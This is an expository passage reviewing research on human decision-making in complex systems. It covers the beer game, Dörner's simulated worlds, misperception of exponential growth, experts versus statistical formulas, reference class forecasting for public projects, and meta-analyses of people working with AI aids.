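Reading a graph correctly is easier than running a system in which one's own decisions return later as shortages and surpluses. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied this with the beer game, a board game that MIT had used to teach management students for nearly three decades. Four players form a supply chain. A retailer buys from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. Each simulated week has the same steps:

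1. Each player receives the beer that has reached the end of its shipping delay.
2. Each player reads the latest order from the customer next in line and fills it from stock. Orders that the player can't fill become a backlog.
3. Each player records the stock or backlog and decides how much to order. The factory decides how much to brew.

A delivery arrives at least three or four weeks after the order, and later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case of backlog costs $1. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but its members may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys. Each player starts with 12 cases. The public buys four cases a week until week 5, when this rises to eight for the rest of the game.

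That single change set off a boom and a slump. Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. As shortages spread up the chain, each player ordered more than the one before, so an increase of 4 cases a week at the shop became an increase of 28 at the factory, where orders reached an average peak of 32. The largest backlogs averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. Then the delayed beer arrived, and within about five weeks the players had surpluses, which peaked at an average of 40 cases. The average team's costs were ten times those of a computer benchmark.

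To find out why, Sterman fitted a simple ordering rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α(T − S − βL)

S is the player's stock, which is negative when there is a backlog. L is the supply line, the beer that the player has ordered but not yet received. T is the target, α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with a β of 1 counts every case on order, and one with a β of 0 ignores orders until they arrive. Sterman compares the player who ignores orders to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because no food has come yet.

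Suppose a factory is 30 cases short, beer takes three weeks to brew, and each week the manager orders two-thirds of the shortfall on top of normal demand. If the manager ignores the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet delivered, he or she orders 20 extra cases three times before the first 20 arrive, making 60 cases to fill a gap of 30. Subtracting the supply line from the shortfall each week would reduce the extra orders to 20 cases, then about 7, then about 2, for a total just under 30.

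The estimated β averaged only 0.34, and five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the supply line. The factory manager on team Grizzly behaved almost exactly like the forgetful manager in the example. When the distributor's orders rose by 16 cases a week, the manager's rose by 46. On team Suds, the factory manager counted the whole supply line and raised orders by less than the distributor did. One person's ordering policy could therefore reduce swings in orders or amplify them.

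Most players did not recognise their own part in the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. Many were shocked to see the real figures. Players who blamed the customers thought that better demand forecasts would have helped them most, which Sterman considered a distraction from the ordering policy. Croson and Donohue (2006) tested this in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* by telling every player the distribution of demand in advance. Orders still swung more widely towards the factory end of the chain, so ignorance of demand does not fully explain the swings.

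The factor of ten is harder to interpret than the swings. Sterman found his benchmark by simulating the ordering rule with many settings and keeping the settings with the lowest cost. The simulation used only the information players had each week, but he chose its settings knowing the whole pattern of demand, which no first-time player could do. On the other hand, he discarded 37 of the 48 games because of bookkeeping errors, and the games with the highest costs were slightly more likely to be discarded. The benchmark does not affect the estimate of β, which comes from the players' own orders. The discarded games are relevant to that estimate, but the remaining players had understood the game slightly better than the rest, so the full group may have counted even less of the supply line.

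When Sterman replaced the players with the ordering rules he had fitted to them, costs fell by about 5 per cent, because the rules left out the players' erratic week-to-week changes. Researchers have since put LLM agents in the four roles.

### Dörner's simulated worlds

Players of the beer game make one decision a week and have an objective measured in dollars. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner wanted to observe people doing something closer to governing. In *Lohhausen* (1983), he and his colleagues described an experiment in which 48 participants each served as mayor of a small simulated town for ten simulated years. The town had a municipal clock factory, housing, shops and a budget, linked through more than 2,000 variables. The mayors had almost unlimited powers and a vague instruction to look after the town's well-being in the near and distant future.

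Some mayors left the town prosperous and others nearly ruined it. The successful ones asked more often why something had happened and checked their guesses. The unsuccessful ones tended either to jump from topic to topic or to focus on one manageable detail while larger problems grew, a habit Dörner called encystment.

In another microworld, Moro, the participant manages the affairs of a tribe of semi-nomads in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The obvious measures work at first. New wells provide water, and controlling the tsetse fly keeps cattle healthy, so the herds grow. But larger herds can eat grass faster than it grows back, and the wells can draw groundwater faster than rain replaces it. The grass and groundwater then shrink while the number of cattle, which a busy adviser is most likely to watch, keeps rising. Eventually the pasture or the water runs out and the cattle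 die.

Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, catalogued 24 errors that individuals and teams made in three simulations. One was Moro, another modelled a chocolate company with more than 1,000 variables, and the third modelled a series of wildfires. They sorted the errors by six steps of problem solving, from noticing a problem to reflecting on one's own part in the result. They explain the errors by emotion and motivation as well as by limited knowledge and memory.

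Dörner and Güss chose simulations partly because studies of real disasters start from a bad outcome and search backwards for mistakes. An investigator who knows that a reactor exploded can nearly always find a decision to blame, even if it was sensible at the time. In a laboratory, an observer can record the decision before anyone knows how it will turn out, and the computer keeps a log that others can check. Someone still has to judge which actions count as errors. Dörner and Güss compare themselves to ethnographers, who observe and list what they see, and say they do not establish which errors are more common in which situations, or whether managers make different ones from students.

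Grisogono's claim that about 90 per cent of participants fail therefore needs a better source than these studies. The Lohhausen researchers learned most by comparing the twelve most successful mayors with the twelve least successful, but there would be a bottom twelve however well everyone did. The 2022 catalogue doesn't give a failure rate either, since it doesn't measure frequency. A failure rate requires a pass mark, such as no famine within twenty years, and it depends on how hard the programmers have made the simulation. They could raise the pass rate in Moro by adding rain. Many participants in these experiments clearly did badly, but the studies don't establish that 90 per cent of people fail when they face complex systems.

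### Exponential growth

In Moro, a growing herd produces more calves each year, so it grows faster. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth even when nothing else is happening. Suppose an epidemic grows from 1,000 cases on day 0 to 2,000 on day 3. Someone who extends the trend in a straight line expects 6,000 cases on day 15, but if the number doubles every three days, there will be 32,000.

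Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, gave people the beginning of an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved the estimates.

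Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) had more success with instructions in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020, when the virus was spreading rapidly. Participants perceived its growth as closer to a straight line than it was, conservatives more so than liberals. In the second and third studies, participants instructed to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of growth and expressed more support for social distancing.

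Because the experiment assigned participants at random, it shows that an arithmetic error can affect views on policy. It doesn't show that everyone who opposed distancing had miscalculated, since some may have given more weight to lost work or loneliness. Higher forecasts aren't always more accurate, either. Cases can't keep doubling every three days for long, because people change their behaviour and fewer are left to infect. People who have learned not to assume linear growth must still judge when exponential growth will slow.

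### How much the failures depend on the task

The questions themselves might partly cause stock-flow failure. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) provide unusually direct evidence in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, although they were testing a different idea. They expected medical students to do well on medical problems, because doctors have to track quantities such as the fluid in a patient's body. They presented the two lines from the department-store graph with six different cover stories, all with the same correct answers. About 30 medical students and 30 other students answered each version, and the table gives the percentage who knew when the stock was highest.

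| Cover story | Medical students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| People in a store | 69 | 27 |
| Body weight | 47 | 30 |
| Body fluids | 33 | 3 |
| Bone tissue | 14 | 13 |
| Body temperature | 7 | 3 |
| Blood glucose | 6 | 0 |

More than 90 per cent of each group could still read the flows, so the graph was not the obstacle. Medical students did best on the non-medical version, and the length of their medical education made no difference. The scenarios may partly explain the worst results. In the glucose problem, the two lines represented the production of glucagon and insulin. These hormones raise and lower blood sugar but are not themselves flows of sugar, so a medical student might reasonably hesitate to add and subtract them. The fluids problem did not have this ambiguity, since fluid entered through a drip as water enters a bathtub through a tap, yet two-thirds of the medical students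 got it wrong.

Wording therefore greatly affects the failure rate, and no single percentage describes how many people understand accumulation. The format of the climate task also affected results at MIT, where 46 per cent of students drew the temperature curve as the researchers expected when they had to draw only that, compared with 28 per cent when they also had to sketch CO₂. In Chicago, the extra sketch made no significant difference.

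Practice also helped in one of the experiments by Cronin and colleagues. Participants had to keep trying until they got the answers right or an hour had passed, and they learned after each attempt which answers were wrong. Correct answers about the stock rose from 20 per cent on the first attempt to 83 per cent on the ninth. Some participants had surely understood the problem by then, but others may have found the right minute by eliminating the wrong ones.

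Learning is easier to see when people control a stock over many periods. Dutt and Gonzalez paid 32 students to keep a simulated water tank at 4 gallons for 100 periods. The inflow rose steadily for some students and fell for the others, but the researchers told neither group what to expect. The students came to match the inflow quite closely with their outflow. They had more trouble when the inflow fell, with an average level of 5.9 gallons compared with 4.3 when it rose. The researchers concluded that people find a falling inflow harder to understand, but their design allows a simpler explanation. The tank started at 2 gallons and the rising inflow began at about 2 gallons per period, so a student who did nothing in the first period would have been almost exactly on target. The falling inflow began at 10 gallons per period, so doing nothing would have left 12 gallons in the tank, three times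 the target.

Working with other people also improves the answers. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct me if I'm wrong*, gave people a version of the CO₂ stabilisation task and found that success rates rose markedly after group discussion. Members exposed the faulty reasoning in one another's answers, so more of them came to understand the problem correctly. This is encouraging for governments, which seldom leave such decisions to one person. But the improvement depends on at least one member seeing the mistake and being able to point it out. The beer game had four people in each chain, but its rules stopped them from planning together.

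Güss and Hermida (2024) found that brief training in common errors improved performance in a simulation. A catalogue of errors such as Dörner's may therefore be useful in practice even if it is unknown how common each error is. The value of such training to an official depends on how long the benefit lasts and whether it carries over to a system that looks quite different from the training exercise.

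### From a simulated town to a real one

Researchers can restart a simulated town from the same day with a different mayor, which is impossible with a real town. If one mayor ruins the town and another makes it prosper, the difference comes from their decisions or from chance events that the programmers control. The beer game isolates causes in a similar way. Customer demand changes only once, so the long swings in orders that follow must come from the players and the delays between them. Economists studying a real slump can't rule out outside causes so easily.

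Sterman considered whether real managers would make the same mistake. They have more time and information than his players, and they can use decision aids. But their information is often late or contradictory, they have many other decisions to make, and their consultants share the same human limits. He argued that his findings would apply to managers as long as they, like his players, could not work out the best decision. He also pointed out that US production from 1947 to 1987 showed the same pattern as the game, with wider and later swings in raw materials than in consumer goods. This similarity is suggestive, but firms may order in bursts for commercial reasons, such as discounts for large orders.

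Sterman attributed the trouble to orders that managers can't see, rather than to managers forgetting what they have on order. If a city is short of 1,000 offices and five developers each start to build 1,000, the city will end up with 4,000 too many, even if every developer keeps perfect track of its own projects. Teaching developers about stocks and flows would not prevent this, but a public register of building projects might. Experiments on individuals can show what happens when people ignore pending orders, but finding out why they can't see those orders requires studying the industry.

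Lohhausen is further from a real case than the beer game is. Its mayors had to learn an unfamiliar town in a few sessions, without experienced staff. They also had no council and more power than any real mayor, so their bad ideas met less resistance. The town responded as its programmers thought a town would, so a mayor with sound beliefs about wages or housing might still fail because the programmers held different ones. Similarly, some of the MIT students lost marks for a temperature curve that later models supported.

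The programmers and their colleagues also defined success. A mayor who closes the clock factory to pay for housing may look incompetent if the score depends on jobs, but far-sighted if it depends on health. In a real town, voters would argue about the score and could replace the mayor before the ten years were up.

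## Comparisons of expert judgement with statistical formulas

Programmers decide how a simulated town responds, but not how real people such as parolees or students behave. To test predictions about real events, researchers have mostly studied professionals who make the same kind of forecast many times. An expert and a statistical formula receive the same facts about the same cases, and each makes a prediction for every case. The researchers then score both against what later happened. This design measures skill at prediction but doesn't measure skill at weighing one outcome against another.

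A fair comparison tests the formula on new cases. Weights fitted to one group of students partly reflect chance features of that group, so the formula usually predicts less accurately for the next one. A fair comparison also gives the formula no facts that the expert didn't have.

### Meehl's count and the meta-analyses

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one defines relevance. The formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and Meehl thought it too early for a strong general conclusion.

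In one study, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting their high school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had the same two numbers, scores from several other tests, an eight-page record and an interview with each student. Their predictions correlated 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The clerk's correlations were 0.45 and 0.70. Meehl counted this as a tie, though the clerk's method was far cheaper.

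In the oldest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 1,000 men considered for parole in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. By Meehl's account, this formula was right for 76 per cent of the men it marked as likely to succeed and 69 per cent of those it marked as likely to fail. Two prison psychiatrists scored 85 and 80 per cent on successes but only 30 and 51 per cent on failures, and they had set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the formula 86 per cent on successes and 51 per cent on failures. Meehl and Recht both favour the formula, but their figures differ so much that the study is poor evidence of how large its advantage was.

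*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons from medicine, psychology and other fields. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. Recht reports that formulas were clearly better in 46 per cent of the comparisons, experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 per cent, and the remaining 48 per cent were close. Recht says the margin for a clear win was five percentage points, but Grove's team used one nearer ten, so some of the results counted as close include differences that would matter to a hospital.

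*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants and students. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
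| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The simple average of the five differences is about 0.1. Experts had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students. But researchers had fitted many of the formulas to the same people whose results the formulas then predicted. When Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this as strictly as they could, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though experts did not do better on either.

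Neither method predicts job performance well in absolute terms. The formulas' correlation of 0.44 accounts for 19 per cent of the variation, and the experts' 0.28 accounts for 8 per cent. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error and some is luck.

### Why formulas win

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people infer something they can't see from facts they can. Its standard equation splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

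accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the facts. G measures how closely the judge's policy, his or her usual way of weighting those facts, matches the best weighting. Rₛ is consistency, the correlation between the judge's actual answers and the answers the policy implies. C measures whether the judge's departures from the policy help predict what the best formula misses.

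Suppose the best formula's predictions correlate 0.75 with the outcome, and the judge's policy agrees with the formula at 0.8. The policy then correlates 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 with the outcome. If the judge applies it with a consistency of 0.8, and the departures from it are only noise, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. To get back to 0.6, the judge would need a C (the correlation between those departures and the part of the outcome the formula misses) of about 0.3. Kuncel and colleagues report that earlier research typically found C to be zero or very small. An admissions officer who gives an essay extra weight for one particular applicant is usually adding noise.

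A computer can often improve on a judge by copying the judge's own policy and applying it consistently. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study in which 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed neurosis or psychosis from test profiles. In 26 cases, a formula fitted to the psychologist's own past answers was more accurate than the psychologist.

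Recht gives a second reason, which depends on how researchers score predictions. Take 100 parolees with identical files, 80 of whom will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 80 times. A judge who knows the rate but has no other information about who will fail, and so predicts 80 successes and 20 failures, is right only about 68 times. If researchers score predictions by average accuracy and the future resembles the past, the best policy is to make the same prediction for every case with an identical file. Recht calls this a rigged game, because a formula fitted to past averages is then close to optimal almost by definition.

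### Equal weights

Formulas would be of little use where past cases are scarce if they needed excellent weights to outperform experts. Dawes tested whether they did by giving formulas deliberately crude weights. He and Bernard Corrigan first put the facts on a common scale, so that a test score of 700 would not outweigh a grade average of 3.5 merely because the number is larger, and made sure that each fact counted in the right direction. They then chose the weights at random or set them all equal. The last column of the table shows weights fitted to one set of cases and tested on others.

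| Prediction | Judges | Formula copying the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies of the judges, or better. The judges' choice of weights therefore added little beyond separating good signs from bad, and the copies outperformed the judges mainly by being consistent. Equal weights beat the fitted weights in three of the four rows. Dawes estimates that fitting is worthwhile only with at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact. The diagnosis study, where the fitted weights did much better than equal weights, had 861 patients and 11 test scores.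 The Illinois study had only 90 students and 10 facts.

People still have to choose which facts go into a formula. Dawes argues that experts are good at this but poor at combining the facts into an overall judgement. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

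### Facts missing from the formula

Meehl's own counterexample was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays. A formula based on that record will predict another visit this Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will not. Experts see many such facts that no one thought to record.

Meehl's answer was to test the experts' exceptions as strictly as the formula. In a yes-or-no prediction, an expert who overrides the formula must choose the opposite answer, so overrides help only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases and the expert overrides it in 10. If eight of the ten are real broken-leg cases, in which the formula is wrong, the total rises to 86. If the expert picks cases no better than chance, about two overrides will be right, and the total falls to 74. The counsellors at Minnesota had far more information than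 the clerk, but their predictions were no more accurate. In many of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues collected, the experts also had extra information and still did worse than the formula.

The evidence for experts is stronger in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes, from a limited number of studies, that such rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgement. When a rule missed fewer diseases than doctors did, it usually led to further tests for more healthy people, and no rule improved on the doctors in both respects. The choice between a rule and a doctor then depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm, which accuracy figures don't measure. A doctor examining a patient may also notice more than the few items a rule covers.

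*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates problems in which the person and the model have the same information from those in which their information may differ, and describes the comparison on equal information as well studied. Where a person has private information and makes the final decision, the useful question is when to trust the person and when to trust the model. Trials of people using a system's advice address this question more directly than head-to-head comparisons of people and models.

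### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a bail judge jails a defendant, no one learns whether that person would have come back to court, so researchers can score a formula only on the defendants whom judges released. Judges may have jailed the others because of something they saw in the courtroom that was not in the file. A formula that recommends releasing many of these jailed defendants might look good only because no one can check whether they would have returned.

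Comparing judges' decisions to jail or release defendants with a formula's is difficult because no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly solved this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. Judges there differ in strictness but see broadly similar defendants, because the courts assign cases without much regard to which judge is sitting. The researchers began with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their behaviour was on record. They used a formula to select the riskiest of these defendants for jail until the share in jail matched that of a stricter judge. At the same jailing rate, fewer defendants failed to appear in court under the formula than under the stricter judges.

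For the city as a whole, the researchers had to estimate some of the missing outcomes. Assuming every judge followed the formula, their simulation suggested that the formula could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures to appear. Both figures also depend on the assumption that appearing in court is the right thing to predict, so a judge who jails a low-risk defendant to protect a frightened witness looks mistaken.

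Selection can also make experts overconfident. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, neglects it, and gets the bad tip he predicted. Admissions officers see how the students they admit do after years of good teaching, but not how the rejected applicants would have done with the same teaching.

### When experience makes a judge reliable

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied fireground commanders and other professionals whose quick decisions were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must contain stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those relationships. Firefighters and nurses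 often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or forecast long-term political events do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

Consultants who advise American lawyers on choosing jurors have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because the people they reject never vote and the rest deliver a joint verdict. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, gave three such consultants questionnaires from mock jurors in a wrongful-dismissal case and asked which side each juror would favour. On 137 test jurors, the consultants' majority vote was right 69 per cent of the time and the better of two formulas was right 82 per cent of the time, a difference of 17 jurors. The reported error rates imply that 78 of the 137 jurors gave the more common verdict, so always guessing that verdict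 would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

The consultants thus had some skill, but the formula had an advantage. The consultants had only their experience of other trials, while Murthy and colleagues had trained the formula on the verdicts of 273 other people who had read the same case, although they describe the two sides as having identical information. A lawyer could get such verdicts only by first running a large mock trial of the same case. The jurors read a short summary online and voted alone, so the result is weak evidence of how they would vote after hearing witnesses and deliberating.

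### Budgets for large public projects

Planners of railways, bridges and dams get slow feedback, and many have changed jobs before the final cost is known. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads. Estimates had not improved over about 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reasoned that planners should have learned from honest errors in that time, and concluded that many promoters had deliberately understated costs to win approval.

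Bent Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, comes from work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky on predicting from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the one at hand. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. Work out the distribution of their overruns, for example how many exceeded their budgets by 20 or 50 per cent.
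3. Decide what risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate by the percentage that would have kept that share of past projects within budget.

Guidance for Britain's transport ministry in 2004 called for adding 40 per cent to a rail project's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance. A city that expected to pay £200 million for a rail line would therefore budget £280 million or £314 million. Both figures come from the record of past projects, but somebody has to decide how bad an overrun would be compared with tying up another £34 million.

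It is hard to tell whether the method makes budgets more accurate. An agency that adds 57 per cent to every estimate will report fewer overruns even if it is no better at telling troubled projects from sound ones. Contractors may also find ways to spend the larger budget. Among Flyvbjerg's rail projects, the standard deviation of the overruns was 38 percentage points. Raising every estimate by the average overrun of 45 per cent would remove the average error, but the standard deviation would still be about 26 per cent of the new budget. The increase would not change the ranking of rival rail lines by cost, although it could change the choice between a railway and a road.

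Direct tests of reference class forecasting have reached different conclusions. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used data from real projects and found that it predicted cost and duration better than two common alternatives. Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, judged it unfavourably after a case study of a Danish megaproject, a national railway scheme. A set of projects is better evidence of average accuracy than a single case, but ordinary commercial projects may be easier to match with past ones than a scheme of that kind.

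In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui challenged the underlying data. They objected to measuring overruns from an early estimate, because a project often grows after that point. If a city adds two stations to its rail line, part of the higher cost pays for a bigger railway. They also disputed that the pattern of overruns proves deception. Flyvbjerg measures from the estimate at the decision to build because politicians relied on it. That baseline is right for judging whether decision makers were well informed, but it exaggerates how badly engineers price a fixed design. Overruns alone don't show whether the cause was deception, optimism or repeated changes to the project.

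### From many small cases to one large decision

Unlike a parole board, which can compare thousands of files, the river authority from the opening example builds one flood wall, and its engineers may argue that no other valley is like theirs. Psychologists debated this issue in the 1940s. Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, argued that even if 80 per cent of similar delinquents reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life already determine whether he will. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill replied that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from past patients either. Similarly, the engineers' confidence in their own judgement must come from experience with earlier walls. Meehl's position was closer to Hill's, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) judges that nobody has significantly improved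 on his defence of it since 1954.

But the people who benefit from a low average error may not be the ones who bear the risk. A transport ministry with fifty projects can expect the errors to offset one another to some extent. A town that builds one dam has no other projects to offset an error, and it may care more about avoiding bankruptcy than about the average error. It can still use the record of past projects, though it would do better to look at the worst tenth than at the mean.

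Choosing the reference class is a larger difficulty. A railway tunnel could be classed as a railway or as a tunnel, and Flyvbjerg's average cost overruns for the two are 45 and 34 per cent. For a novel project, such as a first attempt to cool the climate by reflecting sunlight, any class would be a loose analogy. Experts have no relevant practice with such projects either, so the formula's weakness is no reason to trust their intuition.

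The evidence on individuals also does not carry over easily to policies that change the system they act on. Kuncel and colleagues argue that when circumstances change, a weighted sum stays useful unless a weight switches from positive to negative, which they say researchers have never observed in personnel selection. Such a switch is the central problem in Dörner's simulated Sahel, where new wells first save the cattle and later exhaust the groundwater. Dawes argued that formulas should keep their advantage over longer periods, since no one had given a reason why their predictions would deteriorate faster than those of experts. He limited that argument to the fates of individuals and explicitly excluded aggregate outcomes.

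Dawes describes one public decision that a formula helped to settle. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight these factors, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score had more stopping power than the one then in use and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

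Equal weights are less safe for values than for predictions. Dawes notes that different weights give similar rankings as long as the facts they combine are not negatively correlated. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.8. If X and Y correlate at −0.8, the two sums are uncorrelated. Such a correlation is common when a committee has already discarded every option that is worse than another on both. All but eight of Denver's bullets were inferior to some other bullet in both stopping power and harm. Any sensible set of weights would have picked one of those eight, but the choice among them depended on how much the city cared about an officer's safety compared with a suspect's injuries.

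## Trials of people working with computer aids

Meehl and his successors compared the scores of experts and formulas working separately. In most agencies, an official reads the computer's output and then decides, so trials need to measure how well the two do together. A trial can compare the pair with the person alone or with the aid alone, and the two comparisons can give different results. If an engineer correctly predicts 60 floods out of 100, a model predicts 80, and the engineer using the model predicts 75, then the model has helped the engineer, but the pair still predicts fewer floods than the model alone.

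### The person, the aid and the pair

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To put accuracy, errors and quality ratings on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which also includes a small correction for small samples:

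g = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

On average, the pairs did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an aid did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. But the pairs did worse than the person or the computer alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23), a difference that was small but statistically significant. The table breaks down this second comparison.

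| Pair compared with the better of person and aid | g | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks of choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the aid | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Aid better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

About 85 per cent of the results came from choices among fixed options, and only about 10 per cent from creative tasks such as writing. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that a writer can supply the idea and leave routine passages to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each produced a complete answer, and the person chose between them.

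Two of the tasks they discuss show how much that choice matters. In one, people looked for fake hotel reviews, and in the other, they classified images of birds. The experimenters used the same interface, participant pool and an equally accurate AI system for both. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Choosing at random between their answers | Always choosing a right answer if there is one |
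|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 64 | 88 |
| Bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | 77 | 95 |

The last two columns are calculations. A person who can't tell which answer is better and picks one at random will score the average of the two accuracies. Someone who always knows which answer to trust will be wrong only when both answers are. If the person's and the computer's mistakes are unrelated, this happens in 12 per cent of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45) and 5 per cent of the bird images (0.27 × 0.19).

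People could not have scored 90 per cent on the birds by choosing blindly between their own answers and the AI's, so they must have recognised many of the cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong. The hotel result requires no such skill, because someone who accepted the AI's answer for a random 78 reviews in every 100 and used their own for the rest would also score 69 per cent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the machine at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. They can err by ignoring good advice, or by accepting a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, which is called automation bias. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

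The second comparison is stricter than an agency needs, because the researchers identified the better partner after seeing the scores, while an agency has to choose beforehand. When the person and the aid are about equally good, the higher of their measured averages is also partly due to luck, so the standard is slightly too high. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole loss, since in cases like the hotel reviews the aid did much better than the person.

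### Generative AI and forecasting assistants

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were not generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, covers generative systems. It is a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. Its October 2026 run combined 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

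The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, included a measurement of the AI alone, and experiments that include one may differ from the rest in other ways. Automation adds some uncertainty too, because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage in what they call a sanity check. But extraction errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it is similar to the earlier result, which was reached by hand from different experiments.

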